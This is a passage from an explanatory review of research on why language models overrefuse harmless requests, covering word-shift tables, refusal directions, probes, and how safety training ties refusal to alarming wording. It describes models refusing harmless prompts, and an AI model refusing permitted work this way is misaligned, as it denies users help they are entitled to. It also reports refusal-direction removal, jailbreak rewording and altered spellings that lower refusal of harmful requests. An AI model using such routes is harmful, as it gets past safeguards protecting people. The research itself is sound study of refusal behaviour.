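These figures may understate how well the tables agree on the words with the largest shifts. A rank correlation over the whole vocabulary depends mainly on the words in the middle, where a tiny difference in shift can move a word thousands of places. The seven other tables are also less precise, because the researchers scanned each on only eight prompts. They chose the eight that gave rankings closest to the main table on Qwen3.5-4B, but these prompts may suit the other models less well.

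Sixty words are in the top 1% of all eight tables, and 25 are in the bottom 1% of all eight. If the tables were unrelated, we would expect none. But the 60 shared words make up only about a twelfth of each model's top 1%, so most of the words with the largest shifts in one model are outside the top 1% in at least one other.

A table from one model predicts the words' effects on another fairly well. The Qwen3.5-4B table ranked the words' effects on the other seven models with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85, and for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B it did slightly better than those models' own tables.

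### A different set of prompts gives a different ranking

The second table seriously complicates any claim about which words matter most. The researchers scanned the same 71,583 words on the same model, with the same direction, and changed only the prompts. The new prompts were 40 ordinary requests, each 90 to 170 words long, with no harm words. Over about 47,000 frequent words, the correlation between the two tables' rankings is only 0.32.

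| | Overrefused prompts (main table) | Plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | −1.16 | −0.09 |
| Median | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| 99th percentile | +0.47 | +0.66 |
| Highest word | +1.05 | +2.52 |
| Words with a negative shift | 70% | 4.6% |
| Rank of "hack" | 99th percentile | 49th percentile |
| Rank of "gun" | 98th percentile | 65th percentile |
| Rank of "bomb" | 97th percentile | 70th percentile |
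| Rank of "shoot" | 91st percentile | 25th percentile |

Measurement noise can't explain the difference, because two halves of the plain prompts rank the words almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. Each table is consistent, but they measure different things. "Hack" has one of the largest shifts after a request that already sounds suspicious, and an average one after a long, ordinary request. Perhaps the model can more easily combine the word with a suspicious request into something worth refusing.

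On plain prompts, the upper tail is also longer than the lower one, with the highest word 2.39 above the median and the 1st percentile only 0.22 below it. This suggests that the long lower tail in the main table is partly a result of its prompts. A prompt that the model already refuses can fall much further than one it already answers, which mostly has room to rise. Sexual terms and slurs have large shifts in both tables, but style words move the direction furthest only on prompts near or beyond the point of refusal.

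The main table predicts words' effects on refusal much better than the plain-prompt table does. In the test on Qwen3.5-4B, its correlation with those effects was 0.92, against 0.55. The plain-prompt table did worse because some words that rank highly only in that table, such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton", left refusal unchanged. Both tables did well on the 24 words where they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues chose the main table because it did best of the four they compared, which could have made it look better than it is. To check, they repeated the comparison on 64 new prompts, and it came first again. The 0.92 comes from this second comparison. But the model refuses each of the test prompts about half the time. These prompts resemble the overrefused prompts more than the plain ones, so the test favours the main table somewhat. A table scanned on harmful prompts did nearly as well overall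 (0.88), and did better than the main table on the harmful half of the test.

The ranking of words for a model probably differs for each kind of prompt, so a researcher who wants to know which words cause overrefusal should scan prompts that the model is inclined to refuse.

### Can a word's shift be predicted from the word itself?

If the shift depends on a word's meaning, it should be predictable from how the model represents the word, without running any prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict it with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs and discourages large weights. They kept words with the same stem together when splitting the data, so that the regression couldn't predict the shift for "poetically" just from training on "poetic".

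| What the regression knows about the word | Rank correlation with the actual shift |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens, frequency and length | 0.46 |
| Input embedding | 0.78 |
| Residual stream after the model reads the word alone | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| State at the generation boundary when the word is the whole message | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.78 is high given that the embedding contains no information about the prompt. It means that words with similar embeddings tend to have similar shifts. The embedding accounts for 53% of the variation in shift.

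A high score from a regression on internal vectors can be misleading, because the vectors always identify the word. A post on the forum LessWrong, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, describes classifiers that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at the earliest stages of a model's training, when the model had learned almost nothing. This was probably because a few telling words appeared in both the training and test prompts. That can't have happened here, because the regression's training data included none of the test words and no words with the same stems. Random embeddings would have given it no basis for generalising to the test words.

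The first row of the table is more troubling, because token count, frequency and length alone give a correlation of 0.46 even though they contain almost no information about meaning. Some of the ranking therefore seems to reflect how rare or awkward a word is rather than its connection to harm. An embedding also contains some information about frequency, so part of the 0.78 may have the same source. But the three features account for only 17% of the variation, which leaves a good deal that meaning could explain.

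Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift is a property of the word. Their regressions support this for a word's average shift over one set of prompts, but "hack" ranks very differently in the two tables even though its embedding is the same in both. They report the regressions only for the plain-prompt table. Rare words such as "phytoplankton" rank highly there but not in the main table, so length and frequency may matter less in the main table, which predicts refusal best.

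## Is the model reacting to the word or to the request?

Two hypotheses could explain why a word makes a model refuse more often. The word hypothesis is that the model reacts to alarming words largely regardless of what the user wants. The request hypothesis is that the model reacts to what the user wants, so a word matters only if it changes the request. The experiments with added words don't show which is right, because the model treated the added word as part of the request in nearly all the refusals that the highest-ranked words caused.

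It is hard to tell from ordinary prompts whether a model is reacting to the word or to the request, because harmful requests tend to contain alarming words and harmless requests tend not to. Answering the question requires the less common combinations: harmful requests in plain words and harmless requests in alarming ones.

### Crossing harm with wording

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared harmful and harmless prompts, with and without alarming wording, using 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, and counted as alarming if they contained a word from a list. The harmless prompts with alarming wording came from the safe part of XSTest, and the plain ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Kwon pre-registered the test, fixing the word list, labels and decision thresholds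 before seeing any results.

The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with what each hypothesis would predict in its purest form. The harm score is the average output, between 0 and 1, of a probe trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| Request and wording | If only words matter | If only the request matters | Actual refusal | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | Refuse | Refuse | 100% | 0.98 |
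| Harmful, plain | Answer | Refuse | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming | Refuse | Answer | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, plain | Answer | Answer | 8% | 0.04 |

The two middle rows show that the model reacts to both the words and the request. It refuses harmful prompts with plain wording more often than harmless prompts with alarming wording, so the request matters. But it still refuses 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming wording, so the words matter too.

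Kwon summarised the results with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1-P(\text{refusal})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{harm}}H + \beta_{\text{word}}W$$

Here $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $W$ is 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain wording. The coefficients were 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for wording. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds of refusal. The odds ratio is about 167 for harm and about 9 for wording. If a model refuses a prompt 8% of the time, multiplying the odds by 9 raises the refusal rate to about 44%.

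These two numbers look more precise than they are. Because the model refused every harmful prompt, an ordinary logistic regression would fit best with an infinitely large coefficient for harm. The finite value of 5.12 must come from a penalty on large coefficients, or something similar in the fitting, which would also shrink the coefficient for wording. The odds ratio for wording among the harmless prompts, calculated directly from the refusal rates of 59% and 8%, is about 17.

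The 100% refusal rate also hides any effect that alarming words might have on harmful prompts, because the rate can't go any higher. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of the harmful alarming prompts, 59% of the harmful plain ones and 12% of the harmless alarming ones. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording, or odds ratios of about 17 and 1.7. Kwon describes the 7-point difference between the harmful groups as a real but small effect of wording. But with 120 prompts in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

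Kwon also compared directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.34 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for alarming wording (ignoring sign). This again suggests that refusal is more closely related to harm than to wording, but both values are low. The harm direction accounts for only about 12% of the squared length of the refusal direction.

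The test's main weakness is its choice of prompts. Kwon sorted existing prompts instead of editing them, so the plain and alarming groups contain different requests. The harmful plain group includes a request about how best to "destroy" a boss's car, because "destroy" wasn't on the list of alarming words. Some refusals in that group may therefore be reactions to words the list missed.

The harmless groups also differ in more than wording, because they come from different datasets. Only 54 of the safe XSTest prompts contained a word from the list, so Kwon decided before scoring to use all of them. As Kwon points out, the gap between 59% and 8% is therefore an upper bound on the effect of alarming words. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, also tested only two very small models and identified refusals by matching responses against a list of phrases.

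### Replacing the alarming word

Zhang and colleagues changed one word within the same request, which avoided comparing different requests. In the version of this experiment described in an earlier section, all eight models received the same rewritten prompts. In a second version, they used each model's own word table to guide their edits to harmless prompts.

For each prompt, the researchers looked up the content word with the largest shift towards refusal. A language model suggested up to ten synonyms not associated with harm, and the researchers replaced the word with the synonym that had the lowest shift in the table. As a control, they replaced the word whose shift was closest to zero.

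They also edited harmful prompts from OR-Bench Toxic, deleting words to find the one with the most influence, which was typically the word that names the harm. About a quarter of these prompts had no suitable synonym for that word, and others failed checks on the text, so the researchers could edit 64% of them.

The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell. Its last column gives the change in the share of replies that the safety classifier GuardReasoner-8B labelled harmful.

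| Model | Harmless prompts: refusal before | Harmless: fall | Harmless: fall after changing an inert word | Harmful prompts: fall | Harmful prompts: change in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33% | 15 | 4 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 63% | 25 | 2 | 20 | +3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93% | 28 | 4 | 11 | +1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 23 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90% | 29 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
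| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 5 | 1 | 23 | +4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 88% | 26 | 2 | 12 | +2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48% | 20 | 3 | 17 | +1 |

On the harmless prompts, refusal fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the control. It fell least in Llama-3.2-3B, which had refused only 13% of the time to begin with. On the safe XSTest prompts, refusal fell less, by 1 to 13 points.

Most of the effect comes from removing the alarming word, and the choice of replacement matters much less. When the researchers picked one of the suggested synonyms at random, refusal on the harmless prompts fell by 4 to 24 points. Using the synonym with the lowest shift reduced refusal by another 2 to 8 points. This extra drop appeared in all eight models, but was statistically significant in only three of the seven that the researchers hadn't used to develop the method.

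On the harmful prompts, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points. This counts against the request hypothesis if the edited prompts still ask for the same thing. But harmful replies rose by at most 4 points, and in every model by less than a fifth of the fall in refusal. Some of the new replies may have changed the subject or given safe advice without stating a refusal. The edits may also have made some requests less harmful, in which case a model that reacted only to the request would also refuse less often.

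Among the Qwen3.5 models with at least 2 billion parameters, the fall in refusals on harmful prompts shrinks steadily with size, from 20 points to 8, but the fall on harmless prompts does not. In this series, the larger models' refusals of harmful requests depend less on the most influential word, while their mistaken refusals depend on it about as much as the smaller models' do. The two sets of edits used different methods to choose the word, so the comparison is only rough.

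### Do the substitutes change the request?

Replacing a word associated with harm with one that isn't can't always preserve the meaning. For example, in the invented question "How do dishonest sellers trick their customers?", changing "trick" to "persuade" removes the alarming word, but the new question is no longer about deception. The table-guided edits are especially prone to this problem because they use whichever synonym is furthest from refusal, which was the drafting model's first choice only 8% to 12% of the time.

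Zhang and colleagues asked two language models that had not helped write the edits whether each edited prompt still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted only 33% of the table-guided edits, and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 53%. The table compares these edits with the other two sets.

| Edits | Accepted by GPT-6 Luna | Accepted by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Fall in refusal, all edits | Fall in refusal, edits both accepted |
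|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, table-guided | 33% | 53% | 5 to 29 | 5 to 20 |
| Harmless prompts, same texts for all models | 61% | 79% | 3 to 28 | 2 to 16 |
| Harmful prompts | 58% | 71% | 8 to 23 | 1 to 10 |

The objection is partly right. Where both judges agreed that the request was unchanged, the largest fall on harmful prompts was 10 points, less than half its previous size. On harmless prompts, the fall for the table-guided edits shrank from 29 to 20 points.

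But an effect remains on the accepted edits, where 19 of 24 estimates (three sets of edits in eight models) are clearly above zero. Changing an inert word still moved refusal by no more than 4 points. A model that reacted only to what the user wanted shouldn't refuse less often after an edit that leaves the request the same.

The strength of this evidence depends on the judges, who agreed on 80% of the edits, with an only moderate kappa of 0.58. In nearly all the disagreements, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted the edit and GPT-6 Luna rejected it. GPT-6 Luna also rejected 14% and 19% of the edits in the two controls, where the researchers had changed only an inert word, so its standard may be very strict.

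The judges are language models too, so they could share the oversensitivity to alarming words that the experiment is meant to detect. They might then classify a request as changed just because the alarming word is gone, and reject some valid substitutions, perhaps including those with the largest effects. Both judges may also have missed some real changes in meaning, which would make the remaining effect look too large. No human annotators have checked the edits, so the true effect could be somewhat above or below the figures in the last column.

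### The same word in different requests

Zhang and colleagues projected the XSTest prompts onto the safety direction and found that the projections separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, even though "kill" is the top word in both groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen safe one. A score based only on the presence of "kill" would give an AUC of 0.5, so the projection reflects more than whether that word appears.

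The projection clearly depends on the rest of the prompt, even though the researchers fitted the direction on single words. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the word hypothesis.

The AUC is weaker evidence that the model understands the request. Prompts about killing a person and killing a Python process also differ in their other words, so a model that simply added up the effects of "kill", "person" and "Python" might also separate the safe prompts from the unsafe ones. The AUC also measures only ranking, so every safe prompt could rank below every unsafe one and still be far enough along the direction for the model to refuse it.

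The substitution experiment gives some further evidence that context matters. If each word had a fixed effect, the difference between two words' shifts in the table would predict how much substituting one for the other lowers refusal. But that difference had almost no relation to the fall in refusal (rank correlations of −0.05 to 0.16). The change in projection that the substitution caused in the particular prompt predicted the fall much better (0.31 to 0.80).

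Part of the reason may be that the researchers always replaced a word near the top of the table with one much lower down, so the difference between the two varied little. But the result fits the earlier finding that a word's shift depends on the kind of prompt it follows. The table is more useful for finding which word to examine than for predicting the effect of changing it.

### A single cue in requests from teenagers

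Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, tested whether three closed and three open models adapt their answers to young users. They gave each model 75 requests for film or television recommendations, such as one for some popular series, with a note that the user was a teenager. They then replaced one word or phrase in each request, usually an adjective, with "explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar".

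The table gives the percentage of replies that a language model judged unsuitable for a teenager. The judge counted any recommendation with an adult rating as unsuitable and refusals as suitable.

| Model | Original request | "Explicit" | "Naughty" | "Vulgar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95 | 75 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 47 | 23 | 47 |
| Gemma-12B | 85 | 33 | 47 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59 | 16 | 20 | 48 |
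| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 45 | 44 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 91 | 93 | 100 |

In the three open models, every cue word significantly reduced the share of unsuitable replies. GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern, except that its change for "vulgar" was not statistically significant. None of the changes in Claude Haiku 4.5 was significant. Refusals replaced many of the direct recommendations in Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B, the two models whose refusals the researchers analysed. Some of these refusals were followed by safer suggestions.

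Misra and colleagues take the results as a sign that safe behaviour towards children relies partly on cue words. They describe the user's intent as the same in both versions. This is hard to accept, because someone who asks for an explicit film wants something different from someone who asks for a popular one. The researchers acknowledge that the cue words may change the meaning of the request.

Gemini 3 Flash's unsuitable replies rose from 33% to at least 91%, which suggests that it took the word as a description of the film the user wanted and supplied it. The other models may have read the word the same way and declined. A model that reacted only to requests could do either, so the study does little to show whether models react to the word or to the request.

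Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable recommendations in reply to 80% of the original requests, even though the note about the user's age was there every time. It gave no unsuitable replies to 43 other requests that openly involved alcohol, other substances or sex. Because the two sets contain different requests, the gap doesn't measure the effect of a single word. But it does show that the model often ignored the user's age when nothing in the request sounded risky.

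Misra and colleagues also copied activations at the changed word from one version of a request to the other, in 51 pairs where the tokens lined up. In the two open models they tested, copying in early layers changed the replies, but by the middle layers it had no lasting effect. They take this as a sign of sensitivity to lexical cues. But it could also mean that the information had already moved from the word's position to later ones. That would have to happen whether the model was reacting to a word or working out a request.

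### Do harm probes rely on trigger words?

Researchers can also approach the question by training probes on a model's activations. If the model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its wording, a probe should be able to find that representation. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual probes find something more superficial. Part of their evidence is that their own probes mistook many of the safe XSTest prompts for harmful ones.

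They also compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and has no access to the language model. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets. The harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets differ so much in wording that a probe can do well by detecting wording alone. Probes trained on a model's first layer, after very little processing, reached 94% to 98%.

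Probes were much less accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B's activations for one set of harmful questions recognised 99.4% of new prompts from the same source, but only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. Probes on larger models didn't do noticeably better than those on smaller ones, and safety training made little difference.

This tells us more about the probes than about the models. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples most easily, even if the model also represents harm in a way that doesn't depend on wording. Wang and colleagues make the same point. As evidence, they asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset.

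A model that judged prompts by their alarming words could also have scored highly on that last test, because the prompts came from the same kinds of datasets, on which counting words works very well. The cleaned prompts, or the matched prompts in XSTest, would have tested much better whether the models understand harm.

Kwon got a different result with a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe flagged only 12% of the safe XSTest prompts, but it also gave the unsafe ones an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench prompts. It separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts with an AUC of 0.79, so it detects something beyond alarming words, but not very reliably. When Kwon added a second source of harmful prompts to the training data, the average score for unsafe XSTest prompts rose to 0.89, but the share of safe prompts flagged also rose, to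 64%.

Reliance on trigger words therefore varies a good deal with the training data, even within one model. The XSTest scores also affect how to read Kwon's main experiment, where the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts had an average harm score of 0.23. That score seems far too low to explain a refusal rate of 59%, but it may indicate more perceived harm than it appears to, since even the unsafe prompts from the same benchmark average only 0.49.

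### How far each hypothesis holds

Neither hypothesis is fully correct. The projections of the "kill" prompts rule out a fixed reaction to one word, and the substitutions that both judges accepted are hard to explain if only the request matters. Replacing the most influential word also leaves most of the overrefusal in place in many of the models. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, still refused the edited harmless prompts about 65% of the time, down from 93%. The remaining refusals might come from other alarming words, the topic, or a misreading of the whole request.

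The evidence better fits a third possibility, that the model assesses the request but gives its wording too much weight. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) offers some support from a larger model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. It reports that the model answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they stated the harm bluntly and 340 when they stated it indirectly. It also reports that softer wording led the model to represent the same request internally as less harmful. Those edits changed far more than one word, so they don't show how much any single word contributes, but they suggest that wording can affect refusal by changing how harmful the model takes the request to be.

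On this account, a word should matter most when the model is uncertain about the request, and least when the rest of the prompt makes the request obviously harmful or innocent. The evidence roughly fits. "Hack" has little effect at the end of a long, innocent request, and the larger Qwen3.5 models mostly keep refusing harmful requests after the most influential word is removed. For requests in between, changing one word without changing the meaning seems to shift the refusal rate by 2 to 20 points, depending on the model and how the word is chosen. That is too large a shift if models react only to the request, but most of what determines whether these models refuse must still be elsewhere in the prompt.

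## Does safety training create the sensitivity?

Every model in the word experiments had already gone through safety training. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their measurements on versions from before that training, and they acknowledge that their results don't show that safety training creates the direction or the word table. Their experiments don't rule out that a model learns to react to "kill" from ordinary web text, before it is trained to refuse.

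Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training, which includes safety training, then turns the base model into a chat assistant. One could make at least three claims about what safety training contributes, and they lead to different predictions about the base model.

| Claim | Do harm words move the base model in a common direction? | Do harm words make the base model lean towards refusal? |
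|---|---|---|
| Training creates the direction | No | No |
| Training ties existing word knowledge to refusal | Yes | No |
| Training only amplifies an existing tie | Yes | Yes, but weakly |

To predict text well, a base model must learn a lot about the word "kill", including that it often appears near weapons and crimes. But pretraining need not connect that knowledge with refusing a request. The studies below mostly compare whole requests rather than single words, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

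### Base models and their chat versions

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 50 harmful prompts. They used a simpler form of the logit gap, based only on the strongest opener of each kind:

$$G_{\max} = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{c \in C} z_c$$

The table gives each model's gap and, in brackets, the number of prompts where the gap was positive, meaning the model leaned towards refusing.

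| Model | Base, plain text | Base, chat template | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.6 (41) | −0.3 (17) | +13.6 (49) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 (46) | +1.8 (50) | +15.7 (49) |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 (49) | +2.6 (50) | +9.0 (50) |

The chat template complicates the comparison because base models have little or no experience of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the template turned the gap negative. Li and colleagues therefore regard plain text as the fairer test of a base model. But comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model on templated text changes both the model and the format. The choice makes little difference here, since the gap rises by between 6.4 and 13.9 in both comparisons. Even a rise of 6.4 multiplies the odds of the refusing opener by about 600.

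The small positive gaps in the base models may not be evidence that safety training only amplifies an existing link between harmful content and refusal. The refusing openers include "I", "As" and "No", which begin many ordinary sentences, while the complying ones are rarer words such as "Sure" and "Okay", so a base model might have a positive gap after almost any text. Measuring the gap on harmless prompts too would show whether it depends on harmful content.

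Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed a refusal direction for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the official Instruct model, and a model that a separate project had fine-tuned on example responses (SFT). They then removed these directions while the models answered 100 harmful prompts and added them while the models answered 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of replies that opened with a refusal.

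| Model | Harmful, unmodified | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21 | 17 | – | 59 | – |
| SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |

The base model refused a fifth of the harmful prompts without any safety training. So this model already had some link between harm and refusal, perhaps because its pretraining data included replies from earlier chatbots. But the Instruct model hardly uses the base model's direction, since it still refused 95% of harmful prompts with that direction removed. The two models' directions also have a very low cosine similarity. Some of that difference may come from the method, because the most effective layer and token position can vary between models.

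Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly to trained models. This holds for the Instruct model, but adding the same direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts. The SFT model's direction also worked fairly well in the Instruct model, where removing it lowered refusal from 98% to 36%. Two separate training efforts therefore produced related directions, perhaps because both drew on something in their shared base model or because they used similar training examples.

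Transfer from the chat model to the base model is more informative. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. If so, the base model can already turn movement along that direction into a refusal, and the main thing missing is a link from harmful prompts to that movement. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training creates the direction from nothing.

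*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through its released post-training stages, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction made it refuse less often. This effect grew after preference training, although the direction changed little.

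A working refusal direction may appear during supervised fine-tuning, but this result doesn't establish that, because removing a direction can't lower refusal in a model that almost never refuses, whether or not the direction exists. Adding the direction would have been a better test. The stages also differ in their data and objectives, as Labunets points out, so the comparison can't show which part of training was responsible.

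The refusal direction in the finished model depends partly on the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three methods in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two. It is not obvious why training would do this if it only strengthened an existing link.

### What safety training changes in the activations

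Pan and colleagues looked at the change that training makes rather than at the finished direction. They recorded a model's activations on the same prompts before and after safety fine-tuning, and fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones:

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would equal the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. The matrix $W - I$ therefore describes how the change in an activation depends on its value before training.

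A singular value decomposition splits $W - I$ into separate effects, ordered by strength. Each effect has a right singular vector, which gives the feature of the old activation that sets it off, and a left singular vector, which gives the direction in which the new activation moves. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harmful subject matter and one for leaning towards refusal, and training produces this map:

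$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $b$ at zero, an old activation of (2, 1) becomes (2, 2.6), while (0, 1) does not change. The right singular vector is (1, 0), the left one is (0, 1), and the strength is 0.8. This invented case illustrates the claim about tying existing knowledge to refusal, because training left the model's representation of harm unchanged and gave it a new effect on refusal.

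Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and included harmless prompts from OR-Bench in the training data. The average harmfulness of the model's replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call the set of changes in the model's internal activations the safety residual space, and use the right singular vectors as its directions. The strongest, called the dominant direction, predicted refusal accurately in later layers.

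To interpret a direction, they used relevance propagation to divide the squared projection onto it among the prompt's tokens. In one example prompt, the tokens with the largest shares for the dominant direction at layer 14 included "divisive" and "ideologies", which name the harmful subject of the request. A smaller direction responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another responded to the name "ChatGPT", which is common in role-play jailbreaks.

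The same method can trace one direction back to directions in earlier layers. The dominant direction at layer 14 had a relevance of 0.517 to the dominant direction at layer 25. The fiction direction's relevance was −0.108, so it worked slightly against refusal, and the ChatGPT direction's was +0.094. When the researchers had another model reword harmful prompts to avoid the tokens most relevant to refusal, the fine-tuned model refused the reworded prompts less often.

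This fits the idea that safety training attaches refusal to words and themes the model already represents. But the "before" model had already had Meta's safety training, so the experiment shows what extra training adds. Pan and colleagues also note that a feature from pretraining may be missing from the residual space if it did not need to change during training. And because the map is fitted on old activations, any training will look like a response to old features, so the recognisable tokens are better evidence for the idea than the form of the map.

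Labunets studied the same question by calculating how a small training step on the first token of a refusal would change the activations of the finished OLMo-2-1B chat model. In a middle layer, the average change pointed partly along the refusal direction, while steps on replies that weren't refusals pointed the opposite way. The main axis of the change had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. This is a plausible account of how training builds up the direction, but the calculation starts from a model that already has one, so it can't show where the direction first came from.

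### Harmless wording that becomes linked to refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues tested what happens to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. One of their examples asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The intent to deceive is harmful, but "can you help me" and "create a video" are not. Since the whole request appears with a refusal during training, the model could learn to associate any part of it with refusing.

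The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else. They call the result a refusal trigger, although it is a whole request rather than a single word. They kept a trigger only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then rewrote the triggers at three levels, from a close paraphrase to a loose version that could drop several details.

Next they fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples:

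$$L = \alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first term rewards refusing harmful requests and the second rewards answering harmless ones. The table shows how often two models refused the triggers before and after this training, with $\alpha$ = 0.2. The Llama-3 model is an "uncensored" version that rarely refuses, and the Llama-2 model is Meta's ordinary chat version.

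| Text | Llama-3-Uncensored, before | Llama-3-Uncensored, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Close paraphrase | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| One detail dropped | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Loose version | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

In the Llama-3 model, the difference between the extracted triggers and the loose versions grew from 2 points to 26. This is the most direct evidence here that safety training can make refusal depend on the content of a harmless request. In the Llama-2 model, the difference grew from 19 points to 35, but that model had already had safety training. The uncensored model may not be a clean starting point either, since it was probably an ordinary chat model before someone trained its refusals away.

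Close paraphrases keep the people, objects and actions of a trigger but can use different words. After training, the models refused them almost exactly as often as the originals. Refusal fell clearly only when details were missing, so the training did not link refusal mainly to exact wording in these models.

Xue and colleagues then compared hidden states in a Llama-2 model that they had trained on harmful examples alone. They measured the cosine similarity between the final-token activations of everyday questions from the Koala dataset and those of the triggers, averaged over layers from the 15th onward. Questions the model refused were closer to their 5 to 20 nearest triggers than questions it answered. The researchers take this as evidence that closeness to a trigger causes the refusal. But the model also refused about 95% of the triggers, and late layers carry information about whether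 it is about to refuse, so refused questions could resemble the triggers for that reason alone.

The remedy is a better test. The researchers used 248 harmless examples made from the triggers instead of about 22,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the results for Llama-3-Uncensored, and its last two rows show how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests.

| Test | Before | With Alpaca examples | With trigger examples |
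|---|---|---|---|
| Koala questions refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench Hard prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| HEx-PHI harmful requests not refused | 85% | 0% | 2% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The trigger examples prevented much of the overrefusal with about a ninetieth of the data, though the model also refused slightly fewer harmful requests. The harmless examples worked better when they closely resembled the harmful ones. When the researchers built the harmless examples from looser rewrites, refusal on Koala rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

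In the paper's tables, which cover four training setups and five sets of harmless prompts, refusal ended up higher than before training in 16 of 20 cases, equal in two and lower in two. This mostly contradicts the paper's claim that the method brings refusal below its level before training. The researchers identified refusals by key phrases, so the rates are approximate.

The trigger explanation doesn't easily account for the maths results. The model trained with Alpaca examples refused 96% of the maths problems, even though they have little in common with harmful requests. It seems to have become prone to refusing almost anything unlike an Alpaca instruction. Safety training can evidently produce a general tendency to refuse, as well as links between refusal and particular content.

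Any links a model forms depend on which examples it sees. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for deliberately altered spellings and found none. Retraining on such spellings is meant to fill this gap.

### What pretraining has already built

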